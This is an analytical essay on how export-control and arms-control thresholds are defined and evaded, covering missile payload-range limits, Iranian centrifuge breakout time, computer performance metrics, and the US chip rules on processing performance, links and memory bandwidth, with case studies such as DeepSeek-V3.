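The Missile Technology Control Regime resembles the chip controls more closely than any of the treaties does, because it is an understanding among exporters about what to sell. The G7 governments set it up in 1987. Its strictest category covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all such sales. The founders chose 500 kilograms because a country's first, fairly crude nuclear warhead would weigh about that much, and 300 kilometres because that is roughly the distance that matters between rivals in the most compact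 regions.

A missile can carry a lighter load further, so a rule that covers only missiles above both a payload threshold and a range threshold can be evaded by trading one for the other. Suppose a missile has 3,000 kilograms of propellant and a structure weighing 1,000 kilograms. Its final speed is the exhaust speed (say 2,300 metres per second) multiplied by the natural logarithm of full mass over empty mass, minus perhaps 700 metres per second lost to gravity and air. On a flat Earth, the range is about the square of that speed divided by gravitational acceleration.

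| Payload | Approximate range | Over both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 250 km | No, range too short |
| 500 kg | 340 km | Yes |
| 400 kg | 380 km | No, payload too light |

These are all the same missile, so a seller who could choose which configuration to declare would pick the first or the last. The regime's rules therefore require governments to consider how far a buyer could trade payload for range. They also define range as the furthest the missile can fly with full tanks, regardless of any operating restrictions the seller has imposed. Iraq had already modified the Soviet Scud-B, which carries about a tonne for 300 kilometres, in this way. It halved the warhead and added propellant to produce the al-Hussein, which had roughly twice the range.

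Designers still build missiles that fall just under the limits. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. The limit is working, provided that the missile really can't do much more. If it can, the trade-off clause should cover it, but only if the exporting government applies the clause to its own manufacturer. The regime is voluntary, and North Korea, which never joined, sold Scud-type missiles to several countries.

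The thresholds have also covered technology the founders did not have in mind. Large surveillance drones fell into the same category as nuclear-capable missiles because they fly far and carry a lot. The thresholds still used the same physical quantities, but these had become less closely tied to the danger. In 2020 the United States decided to treat drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour more leniently.

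### Centrifuges and the one-year breakout

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers was built around an easily understood measure of capability called "breakout time", which is how long a country would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped complying. American officials put Iran's at two to three months before the deal and wanted at least a year, long enough for other governments to notice and respond. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that getting the material is the hardest step in making a bomb, which made uranium a sensible thing to limit.

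Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb needs roughly 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which depend only on the amounts and concentrations going in and coming out:

SWU = *P·V*(*p*) + *W·V*(*w*) − *F·V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]

*P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and the small letters are their concentrations of uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.3 percent, each kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 193 SWU. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a country to make a bomb. That amount is contained in 27.8 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, which takes about 5,400 SWU to produce.

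For ten years the agreement limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. Each does roughly 0.9 SWU a year, so the whole plant does about 4,550. Starting from natural uranium, it would need 14 months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Iran could also keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, containing about 203 kilograms of uranium. Enriching that stock further would supply about a quarter of the material for a bomb and cut the total time to just under a year.

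The table shows what would have happened if the agreement had limited only the number of machines. The calculation uses six SWU a year for each IR-6, a newer Iranian centrifuge whose estimated capacity varies widely, and leaves out the time needed to rearrange the pipework.

| 5,060 machines of one type | No enriched stock | With the permitted stock | With ample 3.67 percent stock |
|---|---|---|---|
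| IR-1 | 14 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| IR-6 | 9 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks |

The count is the same in both rows. About 760 IR-6s could do the work of all 5,060 IR-1s, so even a much lower count would not by itself have protected the one-year margin. The last column shows why stocks were limited too: enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes nearly three-quarters of the total work needed to reach 90 percent. The negotiators therefore limited the number and type of machines as well as the size and concentration of the stock, and Iran put most of its more advanced centrifuges into storage under IAEA seal.

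The limits worked while the parties kept to them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that after the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions, Iran at first kept complying, as the IAEA confirmed, then cut back its compliance as the sanctions tightened. Iran later installed thousands of advanced centrifuges and enriched uranium to 60 percent. The one-year calculation also covered only the sites inspectors knew about, and Baker notes that the IAEA's older inspection system repeatedly failed to find undeclared nuclear facilities elsewhere.

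### Lessons for a chip limit

Radar potential and separative work are good metrics because physics determines how one factor trades against another. Without such a law, a drafter can still combine factors, but someone has to choose the weights. The naval powers tried this in 1929 with a "yardstick" meant to convert cruisers of different tonnage, age and gun calibre into equivalent tons. Admiral Jones, an American adviser, valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun because it fired faster, and a twenty-year-old cruiser at 60 percent of a new one. The navy's advisory board valued the old cruiser at 50 percent. If the factors multiply, an old 10,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns counts as 5,760 tons with Jones's age factor and 4,800 with the board's. According to Braisted, the board objected that such weights were subjective, and the Americans kept theirs secret from the British during the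 negotiations. The London treaty instead set separate tonnage limits.

Chips fall somewhere in between. Total processing performance multiplies speed by bit length, much as radar potential multiplies power by area. But no law determines how many operations per second make up for a slower link, because that depends on the job and the software. Drafters can still avoid joining two thresholds with "and" without adding a trade-off clause. The October 2022 chip rule joined its thresholds in the same way as the missile regime but had no such clause, so Nvidia could escape the rule by slowing the links alone. A clause like the missile regime's would have required assessing how well a large number of the altered chips could still train a model, and would probably have covered them.

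The Mogami's turrets also raise the question of what the owner could turn the product into. If a manufacturer slows a chip with a setting that a buyer can undo, the chip should count at its full speed. Physical removal is better, though it may only delay restoration. Under the London treaty, Japan kept the battleship Hiei as a training ship after removing side armour and enough boilers to hold it to 18 knots. Once the limits lapsed, the navy took several years to rebuild it as a battleship. The comparable test for a chip is how much time and money it would take to restore what the manufacturer removed.

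Several limits were set close to the specifications of particular hardware. The 10,000-ton limit came from a British cruiser, and the radar limit of three million watt-square metres matched the smaller of the large radars planned for an American missile-defence site. The 2022 chip thresholds sat at or just below the specifications of Nvidia's A100. Such numbers are easy to agree on, but they don't help a drafter set a new limit when the technology changes. With the one-year breakout time, by contrast, a drafter who knows the output of a new centrifuge can work out how many to allow.

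A chip rule can be stated in the same terms. At 40 percent of their peak speed, the 2,400 or so A100s that trigger the American remote-access rule would take almost 13 months to reach the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Nothing suggests that anyone derived the American figure this way, but expressing it as a length of time lets readers debate whether 13 months is too long or too short.

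The comparison with uranium enrichment is weakest on the amount of work required. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU) under the same assumptions, even if engineers find better methods. Nobody has a comparable figure for training a dangerous AI model, and better algorithms lower it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, limits computation. Its drafters would rather have limited what a trained model can do, but they say no one can confidently predict this before training. They judge that models trained with about 10²² operations using 2025 algorithms have been harmless so far, and they expect to adjust their thresholds as algorithms improve.

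## Operations per second

American officials limited computer exports by speed for about thirty years before they limited AI chip exports in the same way. In the early 1990s they were worried about supercomputers, which help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. They ranked machines of different designs by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A manufacturer calculated the computer's peak rate of operations and multiplied it by 1/3 + bits/96 to adjust for word length, the number of bits in each number. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 16-bit operation as half.

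### Chasing ordinary computers

In 1992, exporting any computer above 195 MTOPS required a licence. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, lists the later increases in this threshold. "Tier 3" was a group of about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India.

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Applied to |
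|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | All exports |
| 1994 | 1,500 | All exports |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, roughly doubling each year, as officials followed the market. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, they expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so they set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched a popular 32-processor server. By 2004 a new desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, several times the limit that had applied to Russian and Chinese military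 buyers in 1996.

Military applications did not need more computing speed as faster computers came on the market. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. GAO counted 172 military applications that users had run on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the August 2000 change had just freed for civilian buyers. The President's report justifying the change mentioned only 22 applications. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) notes that the justification for raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS again focused on availability.

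The officials answered, reasonably, that a licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. But availability only limits how low a threshold can usefully be set, and the threshold must also be low enough to cover the machines a weapons designer needs. Once widely available machines are faster than those, no threshold can meet both conditions.

Buyers could also link computers together. By early 2000, engineers had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit the government set that August. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

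Even for a single machine, MTOPS was a crude measure. It depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and left out the time taken to fetch data from memory and the connections between processors. In December 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that the performance of delivered systems varied by a factor of two relative to their MTOPS scores. By 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had all recommended dropping the measure. The think tank also argued that no single parameter could measure a system's performance. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. The measure's defenders replied that it at least gave everyone a common standard, and that nobody had agreed on a better one.

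### Adjusted peak performance

According to GAO, a panel of government and industry experts settled on a replacement metric, "adjusted peak performance", in 2004. The 40 governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, adopted it in December 2005, and the United States put it into force in April 2006. The metric is the peak rate of 64-bit operations, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second. The new limit was 0.75 WT, which a vector machine reached at 0.83 trillion operations per second and any other machine at 2.5 trillion.

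The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that vector machines outperformed others on real scientific problems by roughly the ratio of the formula's two weights. The weights were thus meant to adjust peak speed for the share of it that users achieve. The bureau also considered counting processors or adding memory and interconnect bandwidth to the formula, but rejected these options because they were hard to define or required more proprietary data from manufacturers.

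The new formula excluded short numbers because they had inflated the scores of cheap computers by up to a factor of two. Ordinary processors had gained the ability to split a 64-bit slot into four 16-bit ones, mainly for video and sound. The old formula counted each 16-bit operation as half a 64-bit operation, so four of them scored twice as much as one 64-bit operation, although a weapons simulation that needed 64-bit numbers ran no faster.

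The 2006 formula was a sensible proxy for weapons simulation, but it is close to useless as a proxy for AI because AI training runs mostly on short numbers. Nvidia's H20, a cut-down chip made for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second but only about one trillion 64-bit operations per second. With the 0.3 weight, the 64-bit figure gives it a score of 0.3 WT, less than half the 2006 limit.

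The gap has also widened. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit speed on Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the group of chips, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. Governments kept raising the old limit, including after the meeting covered in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*. By October 2023 it stood at 29 WT and was about to rise to 70. The rise to 70 would complete a ninetyfold increase since 2006, a doubling every 2.7 years, which kept pace with the speed of 64-bit arithmetic that AI developers hardly use.

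### The TPP formula

The October 2022 chip rule went back to counting short numbers. It multiplied trillions of operations per second by bit length, but one commenter complained that the rule did not define "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced this with total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

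MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so multiplying the datasheet's speed by the bit length usually gives the score. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied, and a chip's score is the sum of the scores of all its processing units.

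Technical notes address ways two people could compute different TPP scores for the same chip. If a chip works at several precisions, the one with the highest TPP counts. The calculation uses the chip's theoretical maximum speed, which the bureau assumes is the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. A manufacturer could respond by claiming a lower speed, so it matters that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) now requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test certain chips before they go to China.

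Under another note, only a chip's "dense" speed, measured without sparsity, counts towards TPP. Sparsity lets recent Nvidia chips skip some multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, which doubles their advertised speed. Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 at 16 bits is 1,979 trillion operations per second, but the figure used to calculate TPP is 989.4 trillion.

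| Chip | 64-bit speed (trillion per second) | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19.5 | 312 | 624 | 4,990 |
| H100 | 67 | 989.4 | 1,979 | 15,830 |
| H20 | 1 | 148 | 296 | 2,370 |

All the speeds are Nvidia's dense figures. The A100's TPP is 4 percent above the 4,800 threshold, the H100's is more than three times the threshold, and the H20's is about half of it. Each chip has the same TPP at 16 and 8 bits because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by quoting a different precision, but it could if the rule limited only operations per second at 16 bits.

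Counting only dense operations is fair as long as developers train with dense operations, which they mostly do. If they learned to train large models with half the numbers set to zero, chips that skip the zeros would do up to twice as much useful work for the same TPP.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

TPP should track training capacity fairly well, because training a large model consists mostly of the multiply-accumulate steps TPP counts. But no developer gets the full peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory and results from other chips, and they stop when something breaks.

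Developers have published the share of their chips' peak speed that they achieve in training. Google researchers calculated in 2022 that OpenAI had used about 21 percent of peak to train GPT-3, and that Google had used 46 percent to train PaLM. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s. PaLM's share is about twice GPT-3's, the same spread that the 1997 group found for MTOPS. The two models were trained on different chips, but better software explains part of the gain, and a developer in a restricted country can improve its software without importing anything.

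Faster chips are also harder to use at full speed. In 2021 Nvidia researchers ran 3,072 A100s at 163 trillion operations per second each, or 52 percent of peak. Meta got about 400 trillion from each H100 on its largest cluster. The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's TPP but performed only about 2.5 times as many operations per second. The comparison is rough because the models and clusters differed, but memory trends support it. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the number of operations a top chip can perform for each byte it fetches from memory doubles about every two and a half years. A point of TPP on a new chip will therefore tend to yield less actual computation than a point on an old one, unless developers find ways to fetch less data.

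A drafter could correct for this by giving each type of chip a weight, as the 2006 formula did for vector machines. But the weights would have to change whenever the software did, and every manufacturer would argue for a low one. A laboratory can at least check peak speed. Peak speed is also an upper bound on the speed the buyer can get, which suits a cautious rule.

The old problem of clusters applies to TPP in full, since the limit is per chip. Suppose a developer wants to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and achieves 40 percent of peak at 16 bits. It needs about 3,200 H100s or 21,700 H20s. The H20s would draw almost four times as much electricity and need many more cables and switches, so the limit makes the run more expensive without preventing it. (The October 2023 rule added density conditions partly to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips.)

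### Shorter numbers

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies operations per second by bit length, so one 16-bit operation counts the same as two 8-bit ones. This describes the hardware well, but a developer cares about how much training it gets from each operation. If an 8-bit operation contributes as much to the finished model as a 16-bit one, a developer that switches to 8 bits doubles its training capacity on a chip whose TPP hasn't changed.

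Developers have been switching to lower-precision arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for its V3 model at 8 bits in 2024, and reported that in tests the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit numbers. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model mainly at 4 bits, with results close to those from 8-bit training.

A chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 can perform 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 600 trillion at 8 bits or 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. Ten thousand of these chips running at 40 percent of peak would reach 10²⁵ operations in 96, 48 or 24 days, respectively. Their TPP would be the same in all three cases, so to keep the amount of training constant, the regulator would have to halve the threshold each time developers halved the bit length of their numbers.

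Two chips with equal TPP scores can also differ in the 8-bit arithmetic they support, because the TPP formula doesn't distinguish between integers and floating-point numbers. The A100's 8-bit units handle only integers, which are awkward for training, whereas the H100 and H20 have 8-bit floating-point units.

Chip designers may also stop keeping speed inversely proportional to bit length. Nvidia rates its Blackwell Ultra chip at about 5,000 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, so halving the bit length triples the speed instead of doubling it. The chip's TPP is 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits. Under the technical notes, the 4-bit figure counts, so a designer cannot add a very fast 4-bit mode without raising the chip's TPP. This rule may overstate the capability of a chip whose 4-bit mode is useful only for inference.

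### Gaming cards and data centres

Graphics cards for video games use much the same arithmetic units as AI chips, so a threshold on speed alone covers some of them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in October 2022, performs 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a TPP of about 5,280, more than the A100's 4,990. Few people would choose it over an A100 to train a large model, because it has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 40 or 80 and no fast link to other cards. It also reaches its top speed only if it keeps its running totals in 16 bits. With the 32-bit totals developers usually want for training, it runs at half speed, while the A100 does not slow down.

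The October 2023 rule separates the two kinds of chip by purpose. It excludes any chip not "designed or marketed" for data centres if its TPP is below 4,800. If such a chip has a TPP of 4,800 or more, the exporter may use a licence exception but must notify the bureau before shipping to China so that officials can assess the risk.

Nvidia announced the RTX 4090D for China before the end of 2023. The card has 14,592 processing cores, down from 16,384 in the 4090, which lowered its TPP to about 4,710, but it kept the same memory. A buyer can make up for the 11 percent loss of speed with 12 percent more cards. Nvidia made a more selective cut for the next generation in 2025. The RTX 5090D has as many cores as the 5090 but about 30 percent less AI speed, which gives it a TPP of roughly 4,750. Both cards were within about 2 percent of the limit, and gamers lost little or nothing.

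There is a good case for a test of purpose. Gaming cards get faster with every generation, and the bureau wrote the exclusion to keep the new, lower limits from catching more and more of them. Missing a few gaming cards probably matters less than missing data-centre chips, because it is hard to link thousands of gaming cards into one machine. Half of the test also concerns design, and fast links, large memory and cooling for server racks are visible in the hardware. A manufacturer that removes these features loses data-centre customers everywhere.

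The other half of the test, how a chip is marketed, is weaker. SALT II distinguished bombers by visible differences related to function, such as missing bomb-bay doors, and marketing is closer to a difference in paint. The manufacturer chooses how to market a chip, and the buyer can ignore it. Nvidia's software licence already forbids most uses of its gaming cards in data centres, yet in late 2023 workshops in China were moving 4090 processors onto new boards with coolers suited to servers. The test also gives little help with jobs that don't need links between cards, such as running many copies of a small model.

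The wording limits the damage in two ways. The rule covers chips "designed or marketed" for data centres, so a manufacturer cannot exempt a data-centre chip by advertising it to gamers. The full exclusion also ends at 4,800, so a mistaken judgement about purpose can fully exempt only a chip no faster than an A100. A better version would keep that cap and replace "marketed" with a list of physical features, though designers would then start working around the list.

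### A fixed threshold and faster chips

The A100 was Nvidia's best data-centre chip when it came out in 2020. Two and a half years later a gaming card had a higher TPP, much as desktop computers had overtaken the MTOPS limits of the 1990s. A doubling time of 1.43 years means growth of 62 percent a year. Other studies, which include more vendors and less widely used chips, find annual growth 26 to 37 percentage points lower, or a doubling every two to three years. "Huang's law", an observation about Nvidia's progress named after its chief executive, gives nearly twice the growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues find, largely because it compares 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones. Most of the effect of that change in precision cancels out in TPP, so the 16-bit trend is the better guide to how fast TPP scores will rise.

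If the bureau had raised the 4,800 TPP threshold in step with that trend from October 2022, the threshold would have reached about 23,000 by January 2026, or 10,000 to 13,000 on the slower estimates. The licensing threshold it set that month, 21,000 TPP, is near the top of this range. Nothing indicates that officials calculated it this way, but the effect resembles the increases of the 1990s, when the limit rose with the performance of commercial computers.

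Keeping the threshold fixed has a different weakness, because it limits the speed of each uncontrolled chip but not its price. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices of top chips doubled only every 5.03 years, so the speed that a dollar buys doubled about every two years. If chips just under the limit get cheaper at a similar pace, a buyer with a constant budget can double its uncontrolled computing power about every two years.

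## Bandwidth between chips and to memory

Total processing performance (TPP) does not measure how quickly data reach a chip's arithmetic units from other chips or from its own memory. American officials began limiting the speed of links between chips in October 2022 and dropped the limit a year later. Since December 2024 they have limited memory bandwidth instead, in several ways.

### Why training needs fast links

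A large model does not fit on one chip during training. The usual training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter, its latest correction and some running averages. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes, or fourteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. Developers can divide the work among chips in several ways, and they usually combine them.

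They can split the data, so that each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups average their corrections. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the groups share 140 gigabytes of 16-bit numbers, but only once per step, and a step can last many seconds.

They can also split the layers, the successive stages of calculation in a model. Each chip holds a few layers and passes its results to the next chip. This needs little traffic between chips, but some chips stand idle at the start and end of each batch.

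Splitting the matrices, the tables of numbers inside each layer, across chips requires much faster links. Each chip does part of a multiplication, and the chips have to combine their results before the next multiplication can start. This happens several times in every layer. Developers usually keep this traffic inside a single server, where Nvidia's NVLink joins eight chips, because the network between servers is much slower.

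### The A800 and H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) set its limit at 600 gigabytes per second, summed over both directions and all of a chip's inputs and outputs. Memory bandwidth did not count. The limit also covered chips that were "programmable to have" that rate, so Nvidia could not avoid it by slowing the links with a setting that a buyer could reverse. But a chip needed a licence only if it also reached the processing threshold of 4,800.

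| Chip | TPP | Links, both directions (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,990 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,830 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,830 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |

Nvidia limited the chip-to-chip bandwidth of the A800 and H800 to 400 gigabytes per second without reducing their speed at AI arithmetic. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of these chips to China.

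A rough calculation shows how little the cut slowed a developer. Suppose the eight chips of one server split the matrices of a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and process a passage of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer needs four exchanges of about 67 megabytes. With the usual method, each chip sends 1.75 times that amount, or 38 gigabytes over the whole passage. This takes 0.08 seconds on H100s, which send 450 gigabytes per second each way, and 0.19 seconds on H800s, which send 200. The arithmetic takes about 0.43 seconds on either chip at half its peak speed. The H800s therefore need about 20 percent longer in total, or less if the software sends some of the data while the chips are calculating.

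That fits the finding that led the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) to drop the link-speed condition. (Confusingly, its October 2023 rule tells one commenter that the bureau "retains this parameter", but the text of the new conditions does not contain it.)

Dropping the condition had two drawbacks. The old test had automatically excluded gaming cards, which have no fast links, and the bureau now had to exclude them by whether they were "designed or marketed" for data centres. Nvidia could also give its next chip for China, the H20, the full 900 gigabytes per second of bandwidth between chips.

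The bureau could have lowered the link threshold instead. At 50 gigabytes per second each way, the exchanges in the example would take 0.75 seconds, and the server would take more than twice as long as one with H100s. But a developer under that limit would probably stop splitting matrices across chips, as one Chinese company did even at 200 gigabytes per second.

### DeepSeek's training run on H800s

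DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its 671 billion parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, using 37 billion parameters in all. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours, about 57 days on that cluster. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and test runs.

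*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of roughly 250 billion operations per token for training. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that is 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a third of the EU's training threshold.

The experts sat on different chips, so tokens had to travel between them. Without changes, this would have taken about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek's engineers saved enough memory to avoid splitting matrices across chips during training. They wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that sends data for one batch of text while the chip calculates on another. They also changed the model to suit the network. Each token could use experts on at most four of the eight servers that held them, and it crossed the slow network once per server before NVLink carried it to other chips within that server. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15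 percent, for moving data.

With all this, each H800 achieved 432 trillion operations per second, slightly more than the roughly 400 trillion Meta got from each H100 when training Llama 3.1. The slow links may still have reduced performance. Zhao and colleagues report 432 trillion as 44 percent of the chip's peak, but they use the 16-bit peak, and V3 did most of its arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. DeepSeek used less than a quarter of that 8-bit peak. Some of the shortfall comes from the mixture-of-experts design, which needs a lot of communication on any hardware, but how much comes from the links is unknown without the same run on H100s.

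The export limit also did not restrict the network between servers, which was the slowest part of the cluster. Each H800 had its own network card that carried 50 gigabytes per second each way, a setup also common in H100 clusters. Nvidia had slowed the links inside the server, but they were still four times as fast as this network.

A shortage of chips may have held DeepSeek back more than slow links between them did. Its network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek has also published its scheduling and communication software. Other developers can reuse that work, which weakens a limit that mainly makes engineering harder.

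DeepSeek-V3 is much better evidence against the 2022 link limit than against chip controls in general, because it was trained on H800s, which the limit allowed Nvidia to sell. Commentators have nonetheless often cited it as proof that chip controls in general do not work.

### Training with rare exchanges

Researchers have also found ways to train with much less traffic between groups of chips. In ordinary training, groups that each hold a copy of the model share corrections after every step. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group trains alone for perhaps a hundred steps, and then the groups share only the total change in their parameters.

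The quality of the result depends on how many groups there are and how often they share. Developers measure quality by the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. In a 2025 test of Streaming DiLoCo, an improved version, the groups trained a billion-parameter model while exchanging 400 times fewer bits than in ordinary training, and the loss was slightly lower. Another Google study that year tested models with up to 10 billion parameters. The loss was about 0.2 percent lower than with ordinary training when there were two groups, and about 0.3 percent higher when there were four.

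The losses are larger in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), which reports results as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. With two groups, ordinary training reached a perplexity of 34.1. Sharing every 128 steps raised it to 35.4, and sharing every 512 steps raised it to 36.4. The paper's variant reached 35.5 while sending 6.7 gigabytes in total, compared with 94 gigabytes for DiLoCo at the same interval. These perplexities are high for large models, so the results are probably weak evidence about a frontier run. The 200,000 gigabytes reported for ordinary training also looks too high, because sharing 128 times less often should reduce the total by a factor of 128, and the reported figures imply a factor of more than 2,000.

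Work in 2026 has moved towards practical systems. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) develops the method further, and *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026) covers the long-distance fibre needed to train across several data centres.

Each group of chips still needs fast internal links, because the group has to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model of V3's size needs almost 11 terabytes of memory, or about 134 H800s, and those chips have to exchange data constantly. Infrequent exchanges between groups therefore weaken a rule about links between buildings much more than a rule about the links on each chip. They could also let a developer spread a run over several sites that each look too small to matter.

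### Why generating text depends on memory

Because a chip reads a model's parameters, or weights, again for every token it writes, its memory bandwidth sets an upper bound for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second from memory, so it can read the whole model 48 times a second. An H20 can read it 57 times. Arithmetic speed hardly matters, because each token takes about 140 billion operations and the H20 can do 296 trillion a second, enough for 2,100 tokens. At one token per read, the H20 generates 57 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 97 percent of the time. The H20 can therefore generate text faster than the H100, despite having less than a sixth of the H100's TPP.

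The H20 keeps its lead only when few users share the chip, because the weights can be read once for all users but each additional user requires more arithmetic. The table shows the upper bound for all users combined.

| Users at once | H100 (tokens per second) | H20 (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 32 | 1,530 | 1,830 |
| 64 | 3,060 | 2,110 |
| 256 | 12,250 | 2,110 |

The H20 runs out of arithmetic at about 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44.

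These figures don't include the key-value cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for the text so far. Each user has a separate cache, so one read can't serve several users, and the cache grows with every token. Zhao and colleagues give its size as 328 kilobytes per token for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model about the size of the one in the example. At 10,000 tokens, a user's cache takes up 3.3 gigabytes, which the chip has to read again for each new token.

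Long texts therefore give the advantage back to the chip with better memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 70 gigabytes of weights and about 173 such users. Reading everything once per token limits it to 7,300 tokens a second in total. Eight H20s have 768 gigabytes, enough for 213 users, and can reach up to 8,900 tokens a second. But that would require running at well over half their peak arithmetic speed, which is about as much as good software achieves, so in practice the two servers might perform about equally, even though the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP.

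Better software can weaken a limit on memory bandwidth, just as it can weaken a limit on TPP, because it lets developers use less bandwidth. DeepSeek compresses V3's cache to 70 kilobytes per token, less than a quarter of Qwen's. V3 can also predict the token after next and check the prediction with little extra work. Because 80 to 90 percent of these predictions are right, it generates text 1.8 times as fast.

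Unlike writing an answer, reading a user's prompt depends on arithmetic speed, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. The H20 is slow at arithmetic. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), each H800 in DeepSeek's own service reads about 4,000 new prompt tokens a second or writes 1,850. At two operations per active parameter, reading takes 298 trillion operations a second, slightly more than the H20's peak at 8 bits. Writing takes 137 trillion, which an H20 could in principle manage. DeepSeek already runs the two stages on separate groups of chips, so a company with a mixed stock could use its H20s for writing and its faster chips for reading prompts.

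### Inference as part of development

"Reasoning" models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write more. So the same model can be more capable on hardware that generates text faster or more cheaply. When the 2023 rule came out, officials could still treat inference as a step after a developer had finished building a model, although that was already becoming less accurate.

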